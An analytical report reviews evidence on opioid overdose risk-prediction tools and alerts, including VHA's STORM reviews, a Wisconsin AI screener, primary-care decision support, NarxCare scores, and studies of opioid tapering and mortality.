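Suppose two centres each have 1,000 patients with undiagnosed OUD. At each, 800 are fairly healthy and have a 1% chance of dying in the next 90 days, and 200 are seriously ill and have a 5% chance. Doctors at the first centre diagnose 400 of the healthier patients and 20 of the ill ones, and five of these 420 people die (1.2%). At the second centre, review teams examine the records of patients with complicated illnesses, so doctors diagnose 100 of the ill patients as well as 400 of the healthier ones, and nine of these 500 people die (1.8%). The odds of death among diagnosed patients are about 50% higher at the second centre, although the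 reviews harmed nobody.

The bias could also have led Auty and colleagues to underestimate the harm. If reviews mostly turned up mild cases, the death rate under the mandate would look too low.

A rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that centres made about 2.5 new OUD diagnoses a week both with and without the wider mandate. This assumes the analysis counted diagnoses up to 9 November 2019, when the main trial stopped enrolling patients. A later cut-off would make the rate under the mandate lower. The mandate therefore doesn't seem to have led to many more diagnoses, which makes selection a less convincing explanation for the whole 74%. The mix of patients could still have changed while the total stayed the same, particularly among the minority who were due a review.

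Li and colleagues' study is less exposed to this problem because patients entered it when their STORM score reached the range, and the software calculates that score the same way at every centre. Their finding is stronger than Auty and colleagues', which is less certain because the lower end of its interval, 1.06, is close to no effect. But the possible harm is serious and has a plausible mechanism, so a health system that requires reviews would be wise to check that patients with a new OUD diagnosis are offered treatment before anyone stops their opioids.

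### When VHA threatened closer oversight

VHA ran a second experiment at the same time. It randomly chose half of the centres to receive the 2018 order with a warning. If they had not reviewed at least 97% of their very-high-risk patients within six months, they would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and supervision. The other centres received the order without the warning.

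The warning did not increase reviews. *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* compares 89 centres between July and September 2018, when only the top 1% of patients were due a review. The typical centre with the warning reviewed 71% of these patients, and the typical centre without it reviewed 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 97% target was met by 11% of centres with the warning and 30% of those without it.

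Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022) reported the full trial in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*. They found that patients at centres without the warning were significantly more likely to get a review, and that the warning made no detectable difference to adverse events or deaths.

Staff may have resented the threat, but there are more ordinary explanations. The two versions of the order differed by only a few lines, and some regional managers imposed their own oversight on every centre in their area, whichever version it had received. The first comparison may also have come before the centres had working review teams.

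Workload probably mattered more. The typical centre had only 18 patients to review in the summer of 2018, and it reviewed most of them. After the threshold dropped to 6.09%, fewer than a third of the newly included patients had a review on record within four months. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is large. Lowering a threshold also costs far less than hiring staff to review the extra patients.

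In the survey of the 89 centres, completion rates were higher where pharmacists had previously given clinicians more one-to-one training on pain and opioid safety. Of 68 methods for getting the reviews done, four were linked to higher completion, including an initial training session and regular meetings to share lessons. About three would pass the usual statistical threshold by chance, so these four are worth trying but unproven.

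## What happens when an alert asks hospital and primary care clinicians to act?

Outside the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), a flag often goes to a single busy clinician without a review team. One such alert in a Wisconsin hospital did not clearly increase addiction consultations. A tool tested in 92 primary care clinics led clinicians to order more treatment but had no detectable effect on overdoses or deaths. Results are not yet available for two newer alerts, in Pennsylvania and Florida.

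### A hospital alert in Wisconsin

Before March 2023, the University of Wisconsin's hospital had no formal screening for opioid misuse, and doctors called the hospital's addiction specialists when they thought a patient needed them. That month the hospital switched on its screener, which searches clinical notes for signs of current opioid misuse. The alert recommended a consultation with the specialists and included a preselected order for the Clinical Opiate Withdrawal Scale, a checklist for rating withdrawal symptoms. Doctors could still call the specialists on their own judgment after the alert was introduced.

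Majid Afshar's team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, as *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*. They compared March to October 2023 with the same months of 2021 and 2022. The study covered 51,760 hospitalisations, about a third of them with the alert running, according to the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*. The odds ratios below come from the *Nature Medicine* paper, and the percentages also appear in the 2024 preprint by Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*.

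| | Before the alert | With the alert | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an addiction consultation | 1.35% | 1.51% | 1.09 (0.93 to 1.28) |
| Received medication for OUD | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.87 (0.69 to 1.09) |
| Readmitted within 30 days, all patients | 13.9% | 14.0% | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |
| Readmitted within 30 days, patients who had a consultation | 13.7% | 7.9% | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.91) |

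There were about 28 more consultations in eight months than the old rate would have produced, a rise that could easily be due to chance. The study was designed as a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, not whether it is better. The margin was half a percentage point, so the test could rule out only a fall of more than a third in consultations.

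That is an easy test for the alert to pass, because the hospital added it to usual practice and doctors could still call the specialists as before. The study compared clinicians alone with clinicians who also had the alert. It did not test the university's claim that AI-prompted consultation was as effective as consultation started by clinicians.

### 4,328 alerts and 34 consultations

In the preprint, the alert fired 4,328 times during 157 hospitalisations, with a median of 10 alerts per hospitalisation. Of the 267 consultations that took place while the alert was running, clinicians ordered 34 (13%) through it and the rest in the usual way.

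Clinicians dismissed most of the alerts and gave no reason for about 91% of the dismissals. (The preprint pairs that percentage with 3,789 alerts, but its other figures add up only if 3,789 is the total number of dismissals, about 3,430 of them without a reason.) Afshar and colleagues write that most reasons for dismissal had nothing to do with the model's accuracy, but clinicians recorded too few reasons for anyone to know that. Of the 355 dismissals with a reason, 102 were because the clinician thought the alert inappropriate.

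A high dismissal rate doesn't by itself mean that clinicians disagreed with the software, because the alert came back each time someone opened the chart until somebody acted on it. If ten clinicians see the alert and only the tenth orders the consultation, the dismissal rate is 90% even though the patient got what the alert recommended. A fairer measure is the share of flagged hospitalisations in which the alert led directly to a consultation, which was 22%. Some of the other flagged patients may have seen a specialist after an ordinary referral, but the preprint doesn't report how many.

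The software also flagged fewer patients than its developers had expected, about nine per 1,000 hospital patients rather than the 26 that earlier validation had suggested. At least 110 of the 267 consultations were for patients who never triggered an alert. The software may have missed these patients, or a doctor may have called the specialists before it had enough notes to flag them.

The team had tried to speed up the alert by letting the software read emergency department notes. Even so, the typical consultation order came 11.7 hours after admission with the alert running, compared with 8.4 hours before the alert was introduced. Perhaps the alert prompted late referrals for patients whom doctors had overlooked, which would be good, but the study can't confirm this.

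The hospital has had an addiction consultation service since 1991, so a team was ready to take the referrals. Many hospitals have no such team. The review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* found that successful use of such tools has so far been limited to well-resourced institutions.

### Did the alert prevent readmissions?

The readmission result in the last row of the table made the news. The American Hospital Association's headline was *Study finds AI screening for OUD led to fewer hospital readmissions*, and its summary said that patients screened by AI had 47% lower odds of readmission. But the software screened every adult patient in the hospital's wards, and their readmission rate did not change. The 47% applies only to hospitalisations in which the patient saw an addiction specialist, of which there were 267 with the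 software and 460 in the earlier years. The university made a similar mistake when it reported the fall in readmissions from 14% to 8% as if it applied to all hospitalised adults.

The lack of change among all patients is not strong evidence against a benefit. The researchers estimate that the alert prevented about 16 readmissions. About 1,660 patients returned to the hospital during the 2023 period, so 16 fewer would be a change of about 1%, far too small for the study to detect.

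The small number of consultations ordered through the alert is a bigger problem for the claim. At the old readmission rate, about five of those 34 patients would have returned within 30 days. Even if the alert had prevented all five readmissions, that would account for less than a third of the 16. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the repeated alerts also reminded clinicians of what the addiction service could offer. That could have helped other patients, but the study did not measure it.

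The specialists also did not prescribe more medication. Among patients who had a consultation, the share who received medication for OUD fell from about 57% to 47%. Counselling and help with withdrawal may have improved, but medication, the treatment with the best evidence, became less common in the group whose outcomes improved.

A simpler explanation is that the specialists were seeing different patients. In the earlier years, 32% of those who had a consultation had a record of alcohol misuse and 11% had liver disease, compared with 22% and 5% in 2023. The researchers adjusted for age, insurance and an overall illness score, which can miss much of what makes a patient likely to return. The VHA trial had the same problem with its newly diagnosed patients.

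A fairer comparison would include everyone the software flagged in 2023 and everyone it would have flagged in 2021 and 2022, whether or not they saw a specialist. The researchers could have run the software on the old notes to find the second group. Their protocol, published with the article, lists consultations among these patients as the primary endpoint, but they reported the result as a share of all hospitalisations. The protocol also defines readmission in two ways, covering all hospitalisations in its table of objectives but only patients who had a consultation in its statistical section.

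The advertised savings are doubtful too. The preprint gives a running cost of $106,100 over eight months, or $6,801 for each readmission avoided. The university reports "$108,800 in health care savings", which is 16 times $6,800. Someone seems to have multiplied the cost of avoiding one readmission by the number avoided and reported the total as savings. At the national average of $16,300 per readmission, avoiding 16 would save about $150,000 after running costs. That is less than half of the $355,700 the hospital spent building the system, and it assumes that the alert prevented all 16.

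### More treatment orders in 92 primary care clinics

A randomised trial, CTN-0095, gives better evidence that an alert can change what clinicians do. It tested Opioid Wizard, a tool that alerts both the clinician and the patient to an elevated risk of OUD. *Pragmatic Clinical Trial to Improve Screening and Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder* (Rossom, 2023) describes how the tool then guides the clinician through screening, diagnosis, the choice of treatment and the first doses of buprenorphine.

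Rossom, Crain and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder*, report a trial that randomly assigned clinics in three health systems to receive the decision support tool or not. The trial included 10,891 patients who had an opioid use disorder diagnosis in the past two years, an overdose in the past six months, or a high risk score.

| Within 30 days of the first eligible visit | Clinics with the tool | Clinics without it | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
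|---|---|---|---|
| Order for OUD medication, or referral for treatment | 14.0% | 9.4% | 1.48 (1.05 to 2.08) |
| Order for naloxone | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.76 (1.14 to 2.72) |

With the tool, clinicians made one more treatment order or referral for every 22 patients and one more naloxone order for every 143. Even in clinics with the tool, more than 98% of these patients got no naloxone order within the month, though some may already have had it at home.

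The tool did not increase new OUD diagnoses among previously undiagnosed high-risk patients. Most of the additional treatment therefore probably went to people whose OUD was already on record, whom a health system can find without a prediction. The trial supports reminding clinicians to treat patients with known OUD more than using a score to find new cases.

I.M. Matters' *Clinical decision tool increased OUD treatment orders in primary care* (2025) reports that the odds of a treatment order or referral were 2.84 times as high with the tool among Black patients and 2.47 times as high among American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for Black patients runs from 1.39 to 5.80) but encouraging. A prompt that offers treatment could narrow a gap in care that arises when clinicians decide on their own whom to treat.

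Overdoses and deaths were no less common in clinics with the tool. The researchers counted orders and referrals, so they don't know how many patients collected the medicine or attended the appointment. They also left out methadone, which clinicians outside the trial would have prescribed. The tool had no effect on how long patients stayed on medication, but there was little room for improvement, since the median was 83 of 90 days without the tool and 84 with it. These figures presumably count only patients who had a prescription.

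An editorial published with the trial concluded that decision support alone has a relatively small effect. It recommended combining such tools with nurses who manage patients' care, or with a network that links primary care clinics to an addiction centre.

### A quiet flag or a pop-up?

The newer alerts in Pennsylvania and Florida come from overlapping research teams. Both alerts use models that predict an overdose within three months, and both leave out patients with cancer or in hospice care. The table compares them with the two alerts already tested.

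| Alert | Who sees it | When it appears | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin screener | Any clinician treating the patient in hospital | On opening the chart | Addiction consultation and withdrawal checklist |
| Opioid Wizard | Primary care clinician and patient | Around a clinic visit | Screening, diagnosis and treatment for OUD |
| Pennsylvania, quiet flag | Primary care clinician | Throughout the visit, without interrupting | Nothing specific |
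| Pennsylvania, pop-ups | Primary care clinician | On ordering a prescription | Naloxone, or a written reason for a risky opioid order |
| Florida pop-up | Primary care clinician | On signing an opioid order | Naloxone, a talk about risk, and better treatment of pain and mental health |

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pennsylvania trial, which takes place in 181 primary care practices of UPMC, the Pittsburgh health system, including some in New York and Maryland. Each practice was randomly assigned to usual care, a passive flag, or the same flag with pop-ups. The passive flag marks the patient as at "elevated risk" in a panel of the record, and the clinician can hover over it for details or ignore it.

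The Florida designers also considered a quiet flag but dropped it after doctors objected. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the doctors said that such flags lose their effect over time, clutter the screen and repeat what the state's prescription database already shows. One doctor, who had recently spent an hour and a half on the paperwork for a single opioid patient, said they would not act on such a flag.

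The designers chose a pop-up instead, and set it to appear when the doctor signs an opioid order because support staff may enter the order before the doctor sees it. The Pennsylvania trial may show whether the Florida doctors were right about quiet flags. But its main comparison is between usual care and the flag with pop-ups, and the researchers will formally test the quiet flag only if that comparison shows a difference.

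A pop-up tied to opioid orders also misses some people at risk. The Florida alert will never appear for a man who buys fentanyl after his doctor has stopped his oxycodone. The Pennsylvania naloxone prompt could reach him, because it appears when a clinician orders any drug for a flagged patient, even a blood pressure tablet.

Both teams tried to avoid the repetition seen in Wisconsin. Hong and colleagues explain that the Florida pop-up disappears for a year if the doctor orders naloxone, reports that the patient has it or calls the alert irrelevant. It disappears for six months if the patient declines, and for a week if the timing is wrong. Hiding the alert for a year after a doctor calls it irrelevant is risky, since a patient's risk level can change a great deal in that time.

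### From "high risk" to "elevated risk"

Thirteen Florida doctors helped shape the alert's wording, five in interviews and eight in tests of a prototype. The interviews showed how a warning meant to help patients could lead doctors to turn them away. One doctor said a high-risk label would be a strong sign to refuse the prescription, adding, "I am going to send you to a specialist".

The designers replaced "high risk" with "elevated risk", removed a red pointer and made the recommended actions more prominent than the risk. They also gave the risk as a frequency, 1 in 125. In the first round of tests, three of four doctors ordered naloxone, and none said they would dismiss a patient or suddenly stop a prescription. But they said they would think again before prescribing to a new patient. A patient in pain who has just lost a doctor could therefore find it harder to get another, even with the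 gentler wording.

While a researcher watched on a video call, the doctors in these tests recalled a recent patient and imagined the alert appearing, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do in a clinic. The risk they saw was also higher than in the live alert's information sheet, according to which about one in 333 flagged patients may overdose within three months. Doctors might react more calmly to the lower figure, or ignore it.

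### Offering naloxone and questioning prescriptions

The Pennsylvania pop-ups use two kinds of nudge. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves the clinician free to choose. In an active choice nudge, the clinician has to respond to a specific offer. If a flagged patient has had no naloxone order in the past year, a prompt appears with "order" already selected. The clinician can accept, switch to "do not order", record that the patient declined, or postpone the decision.

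The second kind, accountable justification, asks the clinician to write a short reason in the record. It applies when a clinician does any of the following for a flagged patient:

- starts an opioid after a year without one
- orders more than 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day
- prescribes an opioid together with a benzodiazepine

Gellad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such requests reduced unnecessary antibiotics and opioid prescribing. A clinician can dismiss the request, but it returns at the next visit where it applies. If the clinician writes a reason, it does not reappear for three months.

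The two nudges carry very different risks for someone flagged by mistake. An unneeded naloxone spray does little harm. A request to justify an opioid makes prescribing slightly harder and leaves a written explanation that the clinician may have to defend. Some clinicians will think more carefully in response, and others will decide not to prescribe.

### What the two studies will measure

Between March and May 2025, the Pennsylvania trial enrolled the 798 patients for its main analysis. Results are expected by mid-2027. The trial is too small to detect a difference in overdoses, so its primary outcome is a score for safer prescribing after four months. Patients get one point for having an active naloxone prescription, one for taking less than 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day, and one for not taking an opioid and a benzodiazepine together.

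Anyone who takes no opioids automatically gets the second and third points. A patient who takes 60 morphine milligram equivalents a day and a benzodiazepine, and has no naloxone, scores 0. The score rises to 1 if the doctor only prescribes naloxone, but to 2 if the doctor instead stops the opioid abruptly and offers nothing in its place. The trial will also count hospital and emergency visits, which could reveal some of the harm, but the protocol does not list pain or withdrawal as outcomes.

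This may matter less in practice, because the researchers assume that about 90% of flagged patients already take a low dose of opioids or none, and that 94% don't combine opioids with a benzodiazepine. Most of the improvement they hope for is in the share of patients with naloxone, from 12% under usual care to 17% with the flag and 21% with the pop-ups added. They will publish each part of the score separately, so readers can see whether a better total came from more naloxone or fewer opioids. They also plan to look at low-risk patients whose doctors had seen alerts about other people, which could show whether the alerts make doctors more cautious with everyone.

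The Florida pilot study, DEMONSTRATE, began in 13 clinics in April 2025. It has no randomised control group because the clinics' leaders wanted the alert everywhere at once. Hong and colleagues will survey and interview clinicians, count how often they accept or override the alert, and compare patients' outcomes before and after its introduction. The same clinics still use an older naloxone alert based on simple rules, so the new alert's effect will be harder to isolate.

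The protocol's main patient outcome is flawed because a patient counts as a success by meeting any one of six conditions, one of which is having no overdose diagnosis and no emergency naloxone. If only about one in 333 flagged patients overdoses in three months, nearly everyone will count as a success whether or not the alert works. The results for each condition will be more useful than the combined outcome.

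The researchers also plan to compare flagged patients who triggered the new alert with those who did not. But the alert appears only when a doctor signs an opioid order, so the two groups' treatment will differ from the start. A better result in either group could be due entirely to who was still being prescribed opioids.

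## What can a flag cost a patient?

A patient can lose pain relief, addiction medicine or a doctor because of a flag, and journalists have reported cases of each. Nobody knows how often this happens. A flag damages a patient's health only if a clinician sees it and, because of it, withholds something the patient needed. Most American prescribers can now see a risk score, but no published study appears to have isolated how seeing it affects prescribing. Far more research covers patients whose opioids were stopped. It gives good reason to fear that stopping opioids harms patients, but doctors often stop them for patients who were already in danger, so it is hard to measure how much harm stopping causes.

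There is strong evidence that clinicians see the scores, although counts of how many states use NarxCare differ. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 US prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) have adopted it, while Bamboo Health claims that more than 20 states have. The larger number may include states that use only the company's database software. Most states require prescribers to check the database, so clinicians can't easily avoid the score in states that display it.

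### Patients who lost treatment

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault, 34, went to a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in severe pain. She had sciatica, worn spinal discs and a bone disease, and was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. She told KFF Health News (*Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*) that a nurse practitioner said, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." The quote comes only from her account. Clinicians had refused her the opioid Percocet before without mentioning a score, so she can't tell whether a score influenced those refusals.

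WIRED reported the case of Kathryn, a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. In July 2020 a hospital admitted her and promised her intravenous opioids until the crisis passed. On the fourth day a staff member told her she would get no more, mentioned the high scores in her chart, and said she needed help unrelated to pain. She was still in pain when the hospital discharged her. About two weeks later her gynaecologist ended her care in a letter that cited "a report from the NarxCare database".

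Kathryn worked out that her two dogs might be the cause. Their vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, some in very large doses. Prescriptions for animals go under the owner's name, so the software apparently counted the vets as her prescribers and the drugs as hers. The letter is good evidence that she lost a doctor because of the report. The dogs' role is less certain, because she also took a benzodiazepine herself for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The company said that pets' prescriptions very rarely drive up a score. Some states now require a paw print or similar icon beside pets' prescriptions, but these prescriptions can apparently still count toward the owner's score.

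Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, takes buprenorphine. When his usual pharmacy stopped carrying it in 2018, six others turned him away. A pharmacist at the seventh looked him up and found a very high Overdose Risk Score, but filled the prescription anyway because buprenorphine prevents overdoses. The score is the likely reason for the six refusals, but pharmacists may also refuse buprenorphine because of prejudice or lack of stock, and Ward never learned why the six refused. Three years later, other pharmacies were still refusing him.

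WIRED's third case involved no computed score. Beverly Schechtman, who has Crohn's disease, went to hospital in 2017 with kidney stones and was too nauseated to keep her usual tablets down. The doctor asked why she took a benzodiazepine, then what had caused her PTSD. When she said that she had been sexually abused as a child, he refused her intravenous pain relief, saying the abuse had raised her risk of addiction. She had taken opioids on and off for about 20 years without becoming addicted. Removing the software would not have helped her, because the doctor applied the same kind of reasoning from memory.

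These cases show what can happen but not how often, and there are fewer of them than the press coverage suggests. The New York Times' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024), an opinion piece, retells Kathryn's and Ward's stories because the same journalist wrote the WIRED article. KFF Health News also quotes Schechtman, now vice president of a patients' advocacy group. Kathryn and Amirault both found fellow patients in online groups, which people have little reason to join unless they have had trouble. But cases can also go unreported, because a patient who hears only "I'm not comfortable prescribing that" cannot know that a score was involved.

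### How clinicians respond to the score

*Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), an ethnography of NarxCare in *Sociology of Health & Illness*, is the closest study of clinicians' behaviour. The researchers interviewed clinicians, observed clinics, and examined the software's screens and documents. They found that the score combines worries about overdose, legal liability and harm to society in one number that looks authoritative but that clinicians can't examine.

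They also describe a kind of contagion from patient to prescriber, in which doctors come to see their own reputations and careers as tied to their patients' scores. Some doctors refuse to follow the score, some anticipate it, and some "domesticate" it by fitting it into their own way of working, but none can escape it entirely. The researchers conclude that NarxCare has not fully turned doctors into enforcers of its scores.

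This is fairly good evidence that scores affect how clinicians think, and it makes the reported refusals easier to understand. It doesn't show how many prescriptions clinicians change, and it counts against any claim that they simply obey the software. Bobby Mukkamala, a Michigan surgeon who leads the American Medical Association's task force on pain and substance use, told The New York Times that he had recently seen a raised score before prescribing opioids after an operation. He reviewed the patient's history and found no cause for concern.

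Other doctors may feel less free to do the same. KFF Health News describes Lesly Pompy, a pain and addiction specialist in Michigan whose office police and federal agents raided in 2016 because of his prescribing. He lost his licence the next year and faced criminal charges in 2018. A jury later acquitted him on all charges, but he was still trying to get his licence back. Pompy believes that data systems helped make him a target. Whether or not he is right, other doctors will notice what happened to him. If a doctor prescribes to a high-scoring patient who then overdoses, the score on file can look like a warning the doctor had received. Refusing to prescribe, and leaving the patient in pain, carries much less risk for the doctor.

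Stefan Kertesz, a professor of medicine at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, made a similar argument to WIRED. The sickest patients tend to have the most doctors and pharmacies, so a tool that counts these makes those patients look like the greatest liability and gives clinicians a reason to abandon them. The article also cites research in which about 43% of US clinics refused new patients who needed opioids. Those clinics refused them whatever their scores, so a general fear of opioids probably accounts for part of what patients blame on NarxCare.

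### How often does a score change a prescription?

WIRED cites a survey of patients whose clinicians had checked a prescription database. At least half reported humiliation, and 43% reported cuts in prescribing that increased their pain and made their lives worse. These figures are rough and unreliable, because the effects of the score can't be separated in the survey from those of the list of prescriptions beneath it, and aggrieved patients may have been more likely to answer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has also warned that database information has led practices to dismiss patients, but that warning also concerned the databases as a whole.

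The other figure comes from Kristine Whalen, the company's manager of data science, who said in a webinar that NarxCare had sped up the decline in opioid prescribing in six states by about 10%. If prescribing had been falling by 8% a year, it would now fall by 8.8%. The comparison was with the decline before NarxCare arrived, when guidelines, laws and attitudes were all changing. NarxCare also brought graphs and quicker access to the data, so even a real effect might not come from the scores.

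A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see the report with or without the score, then compare what they prescribed. In 2023 McElfresh and colleagues found that nobody had evaluated the Overdose Risk Score's effect on patients or clinicians, and no study of this kind seems to have appeared since. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) trial doesn't provide this test because both groups of clinicians could see STORM's estimates. In that trial, fewer patients on long-term opioid therapy stopped their opioids when VHA required reviews, which is a reason not to assume the worst. The quiet flag in the Pennsylvania trial comes closest to testing how clinicians respond to a flag that doesn't tell them to do anything.

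### "Aid, not replace"

Bamboo Health's standard reply to these complaints is that its scores are meant to "aid, not replace" medical decisions. The company, then called Appriss, told WIRED that the scores were prompts to look further into a patient's history and should be read alongside other health information, never as the sole determinant of risk. It added that buprenorphine prescriptions had risen in areas that used NarxCare.

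This is a reasonable description of how clinicians should use the score, and Mukkamala followed it. The nurse practitioner in Fort Wayne did not, if he used the words Amirault remembers, and neither did a gynaecologist who cited a NarxCare report as grounds for dropping a patient. The company can fairly say that these people misused its product. But McElfresh and colleagues point out that the company's user guides recommended particular actions for particular score ranges, which makes it harder to put all the blame on the users.

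The company's own evidence also weakens the reply. If NarxCare made opioid prescribing fall faster, it changed decisions about patients, and the important question is whether those patients were better off. When asked at the webinar whether the company was measuring this, Whalen said it was looking for more outcome data. The rise in buprenorphine prescriptions doesn't show that NarxCare helped patients, because it could have happened without NarxCare, and it did not help Ward at the first six pharmacies.

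In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Daniel Wolfe on the dangers of algorithmic prescriptions*, Wolfe, a critic of the scores, accepts that Bamboo Health is clear about the software's limits but asserts that many doctors use the score as a pretext to taper pain medicine or cut it off. He may be right, but he doesn't say how many doctors do this, and a doctor who wanted a pretext might have found another one without the score.

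### When patients stop taking opioids

The best-known warning about stopping comes from a study of nearly 1.4 million veterans with opioid prescriptions between October 2012 and September 2014. *Stopping opioid treatment linked to increased risk of death* (I.M. Matters, 2020) reports that 57.4% of them stopped during the study, and that 2,887 veterans in the whole group died of an overdose or suicide. The risk associated with stopping rose with the length of treatment. A summary of *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose* gives a hazard ratio (a comparison of how quickly deaths occur in two groups) of 1.67 for people who had taken opioids for 30 days or less and 6.77 for those who had taken them for more than 400 days.

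A nearly sevenfold difference is alarming, but stopping opioids may not have caused all of it. Doctors stop opioids when a patient seems to be misusing them, drinking heavily or taking heroin, all of which can kill. Health records often omit this behavior, so researchers can't fully adjust for it. Deaths from overdose and suicide were also rare, at about one in 480 veterans in the study.

Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, tried to remove this problem by leaving out patients who showed signs of misuse. They used a target trial emulation, in which researchers plan a randomised trial and then imitate it as closely as they can with existing records. Their insurance data covered 199,836 people who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day for six months. After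 adjustment, 0.96% of those who stayed on their dose had an overdose or a suicide event (suicidal thoughts or an attempt) within about 11 months, compared with 1.10% of those whose doctors tapered the dose and 1.28% of those who stopped abruptly.

That is one extra event for about every 670 patients tapered. The increase appeared mainly at higher doses. Patients who started on 50 to 89 milligrams did no worse with a taper, while for those on 200 or more the risk of an event rose from 1.25% to 1.64%. The difference for abrupt stopping was larger overall but could have been due to chance, because few people stopped that way.

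These results may not apply to the patients most likely to be flagged. Larochelle and colleagues excluded anyone with more than three prescribers, two or more early refills, or a diagnosis of substance use disorder. NarxCare's sample patient, who had six prescribers in 60 days, would have been excluded. Losing a prescription may be more dangerous for people with diagnosed opioid use disorder (OUD). In *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* (2022), a study of patients on long-term opioid therapy in British Columbia, Kennedy, Crabtree and colleagues found that stopping was most strongly linked to overdose in those with OUD. Tapering was linked to fewer overdoses in one group of patients with OUD, so gradual reduction and sudden loss may have opposite effects.

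### What the National Academies did and did not study

The National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025), requested by Congress, reports three target trial emulations on starting opioids, raising the dose, and adding a benzodiazepine. None tested tapering. The expert committee had a plan for a tapering study from an earlier report but did not use it, partly because tapering was outside its assignment and partly because it thought another study of old records would not settle the question.

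One of the committee's objections concerns immortal time bias. Suppose researchers count patients as tapered only after three monthly prescriptions, each smaller than the last. A patient who dies after the first reduction is then counted as having stayed on his dose, which makes tapering look safer than it is. The bias gets its name because patients in the tapered group could not have died in the first three months. Other definitions make tapering look more dangerous than it is, and the committee warns that the bias can be strong enough to reverse a finding.

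The report does include a tapering emulation by another team, as an appendix. Krebs, Clothier and colleagues (2025), in *Report of Preliminary Results*, followed 207,204 veterans for a year. All had taken opioids for at least six months in 2016, and none were in treatment for cancer or OUD. The table shows deaths from any cause, with veterans whose dose fell by less than 15% as the comparison group.

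| Reduction within six months | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 15% to just under 50% | 1.01 (0.98 to 1.04) |
| 50% or more, but not to zero | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.10) |
| To zero | 1.33 (1.30 to 1.38) |

The extra deaths were almost entirely among veterans whose dose reached zero. But more than half of that group later collected opioids again, most often within a month, which means many had a gap in their prescriptions rather than a planned end to treatment. Some may have stopped collecting opioids because they were seriously ill in hospital. Their deaths would then appear to result from stopping opioids, although the illness came first.

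Suicide was no more common after a reduction of either size, but only 208 veterans died by suicide, too few to rule out a moderate difference. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* describes a plan to reconstruct, with the help of bereaved relatives and friends, individual suicides that followed an opioid reduction. Relatives and friends may know whether the reduction mattered, which a prescription record can't show.

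The National Academies' *Opioid Tapering and All-Cause Mortality, Including Suicide Mortality* (2025) reviews 31 studies. Only three, including the one by Krebs and colleagues, reported deaths from any cause, and the review concludes that these three suggest no link between tapering and death. That conclusion is too reassuring, because the two smaller studies had hazard ratios of 1.28 and 1.35, close to the 1.23 that Krebs and colleagues found for all reductions of 50% or more. They missed statistical significance because they had few patients. The studies defined tapering and stopping differently, so the similar ratios could be a coincidence, but the two smaller studies are not evidence that stopping is safe.

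### Evidence that tapering can help

At least one study has linked dose reduction to fewer overdoses, though others point to harm. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (Zhou, Pak and colleagues, 2025) followed 12,866 Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California who had recently begun long-term treatment at 50 or more milligrams a day. Those whose dose began to fall within three months had about half the rate of overdose over the next year (hazard ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). Only 75 patients overdosed, so the estimate is imprecise. The study's patients had also been on high doses for less time than most patients in the other studies, and Kaiser had a program to support them, advantages that a flagged patient lacks if the doctor simply stops prescribing.

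*Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality* (Yang, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025) compared older Medicare patients who had one of these outcomes with similar patients who had not. The table gives the odds of each outcome relative to the odds for patients on a steady dose.

| Monthly change in dose | Overdose | OUD diagnosis | Death from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
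| Reduction of 10% to 40% | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Reduction of more than 40% | 0.74 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Increase of more than 10% | 2.08 | 1.60 | 1.51 |

Rapid dose reductions were associated with fewer overdoses but more deaths. One explanation is that lower doses prevent overdoses, but losing treatment harms patients in other ways. Another is that doctors change the doses of people who are getting sicker, which would explain why deaths were also more common after increases. The method makes this second explanation more plausible. Yang and colleagues measured doses in the four months before each death and counted patients who had collected no opioids in the last month as reduced to zero. Someone who spent that month dying in hospital could therefore count as rapidly tapered.

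The CDC (2022) guideline on prescribing opioids cites similarly mixed findings. In one study, patients who stopped opioids for at least three months had about half the risk of overdose, while those whose dose kept changing had a higher risk. In another, patients who stopped had fewer overdoses but more suicides. The guideline also cites evidence that tapering is often followed by the end of the patient's care, which a study that counts only overdoses would miss.

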